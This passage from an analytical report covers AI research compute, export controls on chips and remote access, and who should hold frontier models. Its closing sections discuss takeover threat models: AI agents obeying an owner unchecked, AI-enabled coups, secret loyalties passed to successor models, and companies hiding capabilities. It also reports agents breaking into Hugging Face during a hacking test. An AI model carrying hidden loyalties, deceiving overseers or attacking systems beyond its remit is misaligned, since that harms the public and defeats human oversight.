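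A start-up cannot sign contracts like these. It has to rent whatever capacity the large buyers have not reserved, probably at shorter notice, so it is more exposed to high prices when compute is scarce. It may also be renting from a competitor.

The companies that rent the most compute are now trying to own more of it. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and OpenAI has designed an inference chip called Jalapeño. In OpenAI's own tests, the chip's peak output was 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as that of the commercial systems it was compared with, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others.

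### From compute to revenue and back

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of some steps in the loop where compute brings in customers and their payments finance more compute. Marciniak's review does not measure this loop.

Revenue from customers seems to fund research compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Its spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, though it still had an operating loss for the half-year. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion, which would mean that customers have paid for most of the compute it has used so far.

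The effect of compute on revenue is harder to determine. If customers want more than Anthropic can supply, more chips should raise revenue almost immediately. But total compute spending rose less than fourfold while revenue rose 14-fold, so something else must have contributed, such as better models or more efficient serving. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic links this to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

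Weaker evidence suggests that better models attract more use. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied business customers between April and November 2026, when OpenAI released three families of models. Weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for the company's frontier models and 1.4-fold overall.

Mokski and Sarkar also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing. The more GPT-5.6 had improved on a department's tasks, the more of its requests the department tended to shift to frontier models. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments. It is not statistically significant by the usual test, which requires a correlation of about 0.46 with only 19 observations.

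A more direct loop would have AI systems improve AI research itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In one small example so far, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped it cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. If all of that saving is chip time, OpenAI can serve 25% more requests with the same chips or use the spare capacity for research.

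So far, the growth in agent use has not produced a comparable jump in the pace of AI progress. iXBT reports that daily agent time per OpenAI researcher has grown 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is crude, because the periods and versions of the index differ and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected many released models. Still, if research output had grown in proportion to agent time, a clear increase in the pace of progress should soon be visible.

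Compute does not guarantee customers either, as xAI's unused data centre shows. The loop seems to help laboratories that already have a product people want much more than those that only have chips.

### What outsiders can get

Many of Anthropic's customers pay for agents by the token, while individuals can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription. A subscription suits someone who wants an agent to work through an evening, but its usage limits make it a poor way to run hundreds of agents at once. It costs $2,400 a year, but the tokens used within those limits may be worth more or less than that at API prices.

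The number of customers that pay Anthropic $100,000 a year or more rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, according to Hindustan Times, and about 250 of them pay at least $10 million. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher uses six times the $100,000 threshold, and two researchers at OpenAI's 90th percentile would together exceed $10 million. The rates come from different companies, so this is only a comparison of scale, but it shows how much research compute a single laboratory employee can use.

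A university group has to pay for compute out of the same money that pays its people. Suppose a group with a grant of $250,000 a year spends a tenth of it on compute. Its $25,000 would cover one of the following for the whole year:

- about ten days of agent use at the median OpenAI researcher's October rate
- about 45 attempts at an open Erdős problem at Astra's prices
- the chips for three jobs like the one in Dublin, at $3 per GPU-hour, with a little left over for the agent

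If the university already owns a cluster, the group may pay little for the third option, though it would have to wait its turn. Eight GPUs running nonstop for a year would supply about 70,000 GPU-hours, enough for 29 such jobs. The group could also run an open-weight agent on the cluster instead of buying tokens, but this would leave fewer GPU-hours for experiments.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, which would let a group with a fixed budget run two-thirds more tasks. But OpenAI's median use rose by 62% in a single month, so the gap may still have widened.

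Some academics get free compute from public programmes or from companies. Marciniak argues that companies' cloud credits and partnerships can give researchers tools they could not otherwise afford, but may also steer research towards topics that suit the provider's platform and make results harder for others to reproduce. A researcher who wants to test a company's claims about its models is in an especially awkward position if that company supplies the credits.

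These worries predate research agents. Marciniak cites Ahmed and Wahed, who wrote in 2020 of a "de-democratisation" of AI research, and Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 described unequal access to compute as a threat to what academics could contribute and scrutinise. The main expense that kept universities out then was training large models. Agents add a running cost, which also affects mathematicians and biologists who never wanted to train a model.

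*The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that machine-learning researchers should study compute inequality as a research problem in its own right. It holds that concentrating large experiments in a few laboratories and regions affects which questions people ask, which results others can reproduce and who sets the agenda. It proposes that conferences, funders and developers create benchmark tracks for low-compute methods, require authors to compare their systems with a lightweight alternative, and standardise how papers report compute and energy.

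These measures would mainly change how conferences judge work done on a small budget, so that they do not favour a slightly better score from a thousand GPUs over a clever method tested on one. They would not give anyone more chips. Standard reporting would also supply some of the information missing from most announcements of AI discoveries. The paper rejects the common view that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem, and the evidence on falling prices partly supports this position.

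### Research without a cluster

One can object that important research often needs very little compute. Both AI-assisted teams that worked on singularities in fluids built on the method of the two mathematicians in Madrid. The group in Copenhagen says it had already found the main parts of the enzyme system that Anthropic announced. Some successes with agents were also cheap. Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture for $47, and Anthropic's enzyme search probably used less than $10,500 of tokens.

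OpenAI's researchers provide some support for this view. According to iXBT, they said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people. Specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some of those who worked on the earlier stages had developed solutions together with Codex, and one said it had suggested important ideas. If people at the best-equipped laboratory still come up with most of the important ideas, a small group with good ideas is not hopelessly behind.

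But these researchers could find out quickly whether an idea was good. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research and development compute, not counting final training runs, and much of that paid for experiments. A university group with an equally good idea about frontier models may have to test it on a small model and hope that the result also holds for larger ones. Similarly, the Erdős disproof cost only $47, but nobody knew beforehand which conjecture could be disproved that cheaply.

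A small budget therefore matters least for a new mathematical method or an analysis whose data fit on one machine, and most for research on frontier systems. Marciniak observes that groups without industrial-scale compute can study efficient methods and smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the largest ones. For example, an independent team could test OpenAI's claim that agents speed up its research by giving agents to some researchers and withholding them from others. Giving just 25 people the median OpenAI researcher's October level of use for three months would cost about $3.7 million in tokens.

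## Which states have access to research compute?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, but a country's researchers can also use chips that are somewhere else. A state's position depends on four things that do not always go together:

- chips on its soil, which its government can tax, inspect and regulate
- chips that its companies own, at home or abroad
- legal authority over chips, meaning the power to decide who may buy or use them
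- permission to use foreign models, which matters wherever local companies do not build the best ones

Several countries are involved in owning, using and regulating the chips in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry. One of the main sites belongs to Bridge Data Centres, which is backed by the American investment firm Bain Capital. The tenants are probably Chinese, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The United States claims authority over the chips because they contain American technology, and in November 2026 Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysian scientists may have no time on these chips, even if they work nearby, and no permission to use restricted models.

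Two governments can also have authority over the same data centre. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement can compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere in the world. In June 2025 Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that it could not guarantee that even data kept in France was protected from US authorities, according to CipherTalk's *Sovereign Compute*. An American court may therefore be able to obtain unpublished results that a French laboratory stores on Microsoft's servers in France.

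Sellers of "sovereign" compute rarely specify which of these things the buyer gets. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *The Sovereignty Gap in Compute* (2026), buyers are committing hundreds of billions of dollars without an agreed definition of "sovereign".

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map where public cloud companies keep their GPUs. They took a census of the largest providers' cloud regions, the locations where customers can choose to rent compute, and interviewed experts about what might explain the pattern. They sorted countries into three groups.

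| Group | Public cloud AI compute in the country |
|---|---|
| Compute North | Chips suited to training models |
| Compute South | Chips better suited to running models |
| Compute Desert | None |

The divide between Compute North and Compute South matters less for autonomous research than for building models, because an agent needs inference, which a Compute South country can supply. A machine-learning group there would still have trouble running large experiments.

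The census covers only the public cloud, so it leaves out national supercomputers, university clusters and AI companies' private data centres. It also counts cloud regions rather than the chips in each one. A follow-up from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, listed on a Chinese research site as *人工智能计算主权* (AI compute sovereignty), applies the same method to nine providers with about 70% of the market. It also records the nationality of the companies that own the data centres and of those that supply the chips.

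The map also cannot show who uses the chips, because customers can rent them from abroad. A researcher in a Compute Desert can buy tokens or GPU-hours, but poor countries buy very little. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that in 2023 high-income countries bought 84% of US cloud-computing exports, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries roughly none. These figures cover every kind of cloud service and predate research agents, but they suggest that countries without chips mostly do not make up for the lack by renting.

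### National shares

Pilz and colleagues gathered data on known AI clusters for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and Epoch AI now maintains the dataset. As of May 2025, about three-quarters of the clusters' performance was in the United States and 15% was in China. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the newest estimate, uses customs records and domestic production instead. It reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects shares for 2031, measured by the power the chips draw. In the table, the last column and the American share for 2031 are calculated by subtraction.

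| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute added since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Forecast for 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% |

The methods differ, so the first two rows do not show that China's share fell. Europe would have about 5 percentage points of the 16% for everyone else in 2031.

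Ownership is similarly concentrated. Five American cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the world's AI chips, and their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of those chips are abroad, and customers from many countries rent them. The United States also has legal authority over chips these companies don't own, because it regulates exports of Nvidia's chips regardless of destination or buyer.

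### Chip sales to China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. President Trump changed this policy in December 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought or reduce the supply available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which incurred a 25% tariff on the way to China. Chinese buyers also had to follow export-compliance procedures.

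The US approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government then held the companies back. It wants them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worries that the H200s have hidden vulnerabilities, since they pass through American territory before delivery.

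Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. At the end of November American policy still allowed some sales, but China was keeping out much of what had already arrived. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested China might get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

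### Renting chips from abroad

Export controls used to cover the chip but not the service of computing on it, so a Chinese company could rent in Malaysia what it could not import. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule against this. It applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any of the other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule works as follows:

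1. A supplier of advanced chips asks a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them.
2. If the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies, it needs a licence to ship.
3. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows.
4. A data centre that starts serving restricted companies later needs a licence itself, even for chips it installed earlier.
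5. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for a chip's computing power. ChinaTalk equates this with about 760 Nvidia H100s. Running all year, they would supply about 6.7 million GPU-hours, enough for nearly 2,800 jobs like the one in Dublin. A company can therefore still rent enough compute without a licence to run a substantial research programme, but not enough to train a frontier model.

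The rule also affects access to models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is required when somebody uses the computing power to train or supply models for restricted companies. A data centre cannot avoid the rule by selling a Chinese company a model's output instead of the chips.

Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department may also respond with import restrictions or blacklisting if a country tolerates evasion.

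The rule's legal basis is doubtful. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS can lawfully impose every part of the rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces it.

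### What China does instead

China's domestic chips fall far short of replacing American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that share could fall to around 1% unless Huawei can get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

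Chinese companies fill part of the gap with rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that these made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented chips to make up 24% of the total by the end of the year, with three-quarters of them in South-east Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimate in April was more than a third, so these figures are uncertain. If rented chips do make up a fifth, and about 10% of the world's AI compute is in China, Chinese companies use roughly 12.5% of the world's total.

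ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the rented pool. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

ChinaTalk modelled how long the new rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of compute. The delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, so a six-month delay would require stopping around half of that compute. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed by less, because Chinese developers can learn from models that others have already built.

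The rule's reach depends largely on an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is ByteDance, TikTok's parent. If BIS interprets the exception broadly, Chinese companies could keep using much of this capacity. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States for now, so a Chinese company could still rent compute in Virginia.

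China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. Epoch AI made one estimate from allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the resale market inside China, and the two distributions overlap substantially. A gap in trade data is another possible sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

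A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights does not need chips to serve foreign users, who can run the model themselves. Other Chinese companies can adapt the model and run fewer experiments of their own. Foreign governments also benefit because nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded, although open-weight models are usually some months behind the best closed ones.

Lifting the controls would not by itself give Chinese companies as much compute as American ones. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they have much less to spend on chips.

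### Build, rent, pool or bargain

Other states cannot match either country's total, but most research does not require that much compute. They can build their own capacity, rent it, share it with other states or offer something in exchange for access.

Brazil's AI plan for 2024 to 2028 allocates about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion), including 5.7 billion reais for a national cloud with a supercomputer for training models in Portuguese. Two state companies, Serpro and Dataprev, are to run the cloud. Brazil would host and own the chips and regulate their use. But it is one of the five countries that now need an American licence for advanced chips, and its state companies do not qualify for the exemption. Unless Brazil finds another supplier, the cloud depends on US approval.

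The World Bank notes that a local data centre needs affordable, reliable electricity and high local demand, and that it can strain the grid and raise land prices. A poor country with few AI researchers may have neither the electricity nor the demand.

Renting avoids the construction, but the supplier keeps control of the chips. Tencent had reportedly arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years. Oracle cancelled the deal in early November, after American officials expressed concerns and before the new rule came out. Most middle powers would attract less suspicion and need far fewer chips. Renting 1,000 GPUs for a year at $3 per GPU-hour costs about $26 million and provides enough computing time for 3,650 jobs like the Dublin one.

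Small countries can pool money to get a share of a supercomputer that none of them would buy alone. LUMI, which opened in Finland in 2022, has nearly 12,000 AMD GPUs and cost about €200 million. The European Union's supercomputing programme paid half and controls half of the capacity. Finland and a group of other European countries paid the rest, and each gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. The members jointly own the machine and have a say in its rules, but replacing the chips depends on US exports because AMD is an American company.

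The Republic of Agora (2025) favours this sort of cooperation among allies over isolated national clouds, which it expects to bring huge economic costs and split the global technology system. That argument is strongest for countries that trust one another's courts and export policies. If a country outside such a group relies on a foreign partner, it gives another government the power to refuse it access to compute.

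The United Arab Emirates bargained with the United States for access to compute. In May 2025 the two countries announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, where American companies would run much of the computing. In return, the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own and to tighten safeguards against the diversion of chips. Few countries have that much capital to offer. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

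A country with neither capital nor cheap power could still raise money for compute by taxing AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on inference collected by the country where the model is used. At their example rate of 10%, $100 million of spending on tokens would raise $10 million, which a government could put towards compute. They would exempt businesses that use AI as an input. Unless universities were also exempt, the tax would make research agents 10% more expensive. They also consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes, and a small country would struggle to resist.

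### When a supplier cuts access

Governments that worry about a cut-off can point to a recent case. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Nvidia had manufacturers halt deliveries of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand after the November rule. The rule required licences for these countries but did not ban sales. Chip sellers also went beyond the rule by refusing to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese customers. Nvidia had previously objected only when Chinese companies rented more than half of a provider's capacity.

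The damage spread to companies whose home governments had no part in the dispute. Banks suspended a planned $500 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore cloud provider that had agreed to supply ByteDance, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, a Turkish report that also cites the Financial Times. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, counts four loans totalling $7.8 billion that face delays or extra reviews, but reports no cancellations. Malaysia has a lot at stake, because data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A local university that had ordered Nvidia servers would presumably have had to wait too.

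A state that bought chips before a halt to shipments can keep using them for years, while a state that rents them may lose access as soon as the provider ends the contract. Owning chips only delays the effects of a halt, however, because the chips age and the replacements come from the same supplier.

That time is expensive if the chips are often idle. Owning a chip becomes cheaper than renting one after

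hours of use = purchase cost ÷ (rental price per hour − running cost per hour)

Suppose a GPU and its share of the building cost $50,000, running it costs $0.50 an hour, and renting a similar one costs $3 an hour. Owning becomes cheaper than renting after 20,000 hours of use, or 46% of a five-year life. A national cluster used less than that costs more than renting, even before counting staff. Renters also benefit when prices fall. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip dropped about 7% in a month as Asian providers who had lost their Chinese customers looked for new ones.

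Renting is also adequate for much of the research that agents have done so far. The $47 disproof of an Erdős conjecture, for example, would have cost about the same from any country where the model was on sale. For work of that size, a government might reasonably decide that the risk of losing access does not justify building a data centre.

A state can take a middle course by owning enough chips for work that cannot stop, keeping a good open-weight model on them, and renting the rest of its compute. A hospital system or a weather service could then keep running during a dispute with Washington, though more slowly. This approach would not help a state that wants the strongest models, such as the unreleased one that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

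## Should the strongest research systems be held by few or by many?

A university with money, chips and a good research question can still lack permission to use the strongest AI models. In 2026 the companies that built those models mostly decided who could use them. Restricting access to a few people could give them power that nobody else can check, but wide access would include people who want to attack computer systems or build weapons.

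Permission to use a model gives most users little power, because they cannot afford to run it at a laboratory's scale. But attackers may need far less compute if, as Ord pointed out, they want help with only a few tasks. Opening a model to everybody can therefore help attackers while barely narrowing the gap in power between a frontier laboratory and everyone else.

### The argument against few holders

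80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that advanced AI could leave a handful of people making all the important decisions about the future. Each step of the argument depends on a premise that could be wrong.

| Step | What has to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group carries out projects that now take many thousands of people | Agents can do most of the work and follow the group's orders | People still have to supply ideas, judgement or physical labour |
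| The group has far better AI than anyone else | A developer keeps its best models for itself, or uses them to pull ahead of its rivals | Rivals catch up, or AI capabilities reach a ceiling |
| The group turns this advantage into political power | Courts, voters, officials and soldiers cannot stop it in time | Institutions act while they still have the means |
| The group keeps its power | Strikes and uprisings no longer hurt it | A rival state or company remains strong enough to resist |

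The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to convince them that the work is good, or at least acceptable. Otherwise, some will refuse, resign or talk to journalists. A workforce of AI agents would remove this check if the agents did whatever their owner asked.

Agents cannot yet replace such a workforce, since even OpenAI's agents complete only about a third of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But the check weakens long before agents can do everything, because a leader who needs 1,000 people instead of 100,000 can choose them for their loyalty.

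The military route to power is a coup that uses AI in place of soldiers. A head of state could have military systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they seem to work normally while serving somebody else's aims, and AI systems that help train their successors could pass the loyalty on. A country or company far ahead in hacking could also disable or take over another's military systems. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup by persuading other forces not to intervene, but also that mature democracies almost never have coups, so the argument holds only if AI changes this long-standing pattern.

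The economic routes are slower. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less financial reason to look after everyone else. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could also outgrow the rest of the world combined. No company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and to get from 1% to 99%, a company would have to double relative to everyone else about 13 times. Even at one doubling a year, it would have to keep its monopoly for about 13 years, during which governments could tax it or break it up. 80,000 Hours calls the economic routes quite speculative.

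Both routes are easier if other people do not understand what is happening. A company could hide what its models can do, sell AI advisers that subtly favour its interests, or aim a personalised lobbying campaign at every member of a legislature. It is unclear how well such campaigns would work.

None of this has happened, so the case is an extrapolation from past coups, monopolies and waves of automation. 80,000 Hours still ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, partly because the harm could last so long. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies.

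### Do early leads compound?

The second step is the one researchers have come closest to measuring. A company could get far ahead if its AI improved AI research, which produced better AI, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips. In their model, that happens when

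return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The first term is set at 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, because models gain about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index when training becomes 2.7 times more efficient. For the product to exceed 1, the middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives the 15% threshold. The estimated gain is 9% per point, which is probably too high, and it makes the product about 0.6.

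A loop of that strength cannot sustain itself, but it can still magnify a lead. Suppose one laboratory always puts 20% more effort into research than its rival, both train on the same amount of compute, and neither learns anything from the other. By a rough extension of the same model, the leader's eventual advantage in index points is

lead = 6.5 × ln 1.2 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

| Research gain per index point | Strength of the loop | Eventual lead in index points |
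|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 9% | 0.59 | 2.9 |
| 12% | 0.78 | 5.4 |
| 14% | 0.91 | 13 |

One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 9%, 20% more effort gives a lead of about three points, which a competitor could tolerate. At 14%, the same extra effort gives a lead larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, even though the loop is still below the threshold. So a company could gain a worrying lead before progress becomes self-sustaining.

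In this calculation, the leader stays just under a month ahead because the same loop speeds up the follower. The lead comes to matter more only because each month brings more progress. Whether a month is enough to do something irreversible depends on how quickly governments and rivals can react.

Real leads are probably smaller, because laboratories learn from one another. Open-weight models were only about four months behind the best released closed models in early 2026, and OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumour. Acceleration could also stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI speeds up some parts of model training but not others. For example, chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become only twice as fast. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so a company would need more chips to benefit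 from them.

On the other hand, the research gain per point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They think such an acceleration could turn even small differences in technical skill between developers into large differences in power. They cite an August 2025 study in which forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) said 8%.

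So far, no laboratory seems to have pulled far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and by September OpenAI had a model it considered dangerous enough to restrict. In mathematics, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution within three months. These are only rough signs of parity, since the companies may differ more in the models they have not released.

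### The argument against many holders

The misuse argument begins with the fact that knowing about a software flaw helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to exploit it. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An agent that can work on a proof for days can also spend days looking for a way into a network. People who make this argument also fear that similar help could enable more people to develop biological weapons.

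The number of users matters because one attacker may be enough to cause serious harm. Suppose each user independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 2% with 200 users, but an attack is almost certain with 200,000. Vetting lowers the risk per user, but a company cannot examine 200,000 applicants as closely as 200.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and a government can order it to do so. According to a notice from Anthropic, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's models. But nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that is unsure about a model can avoid an irreversible release by first giving a small group access through its servers and widening access later.

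This is a good reason for caution with open weights, but it does not settle who should have access to hosted models. Extreme concentration of power may also be impossible to undo, so delaying access could do permanent harm if it lets one group get too far ahead.

80,000 Hours accepts that concentration could reduce some dangers. A sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to cut corners on safety, and fewer people could misuse its models. But competing to become the sole developer could make every competitor more reckless. Regulation, international agreements and better safeguards could reduce the same dangers without leaving one group in charge.

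Keeping outsiders away from a model also does not prevent accidents inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the agents inside the company had weaker safeguards than its public products.

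A temporary restriction makes the most sense where defenders can use the time, as they can in software. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Biological threats are harder to prepare for, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen by a software update. A few months' head start helps much less against these threats, so the case for a longer restriction is stronger.

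### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 only through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that they could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code.

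Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The main criterion was how much damage an attack on an organisation's code could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic consulted existing partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government, but the announcement mentions no way for a rejected organisation to appeal.

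By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Finding flaws had become easier than checking, disclosing and repairing them, and more users would have reported more flaws to maintainers who were already overloaded. This supports Anthropic's decision to expand slowly. However, people outside the programme could not use the model to check their own software. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools. If that means 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were one in a thousand of those who would need access.

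The restriction also covered the whole model, so mathematicians and historians had to wait because of a danger unrelated to their work. Anthropic said it would not offer the same abilities to the public until it had much stronger safeguards, which, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built.

Four of the 11 outside launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and all four have invested in the company or committed to do so. Billions of people depend on their products, which is an obvious security reason to include them. But when a company chooses who gets its best model, outsiders cannot tell how much its commercial relationships influenced the choice.

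### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some of Astra's functions instead of the whole model. In August it slowed the release for more safety testing because the model might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers and developers within days. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that even this short wait frustrated users, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised.

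The full hacking functions went to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

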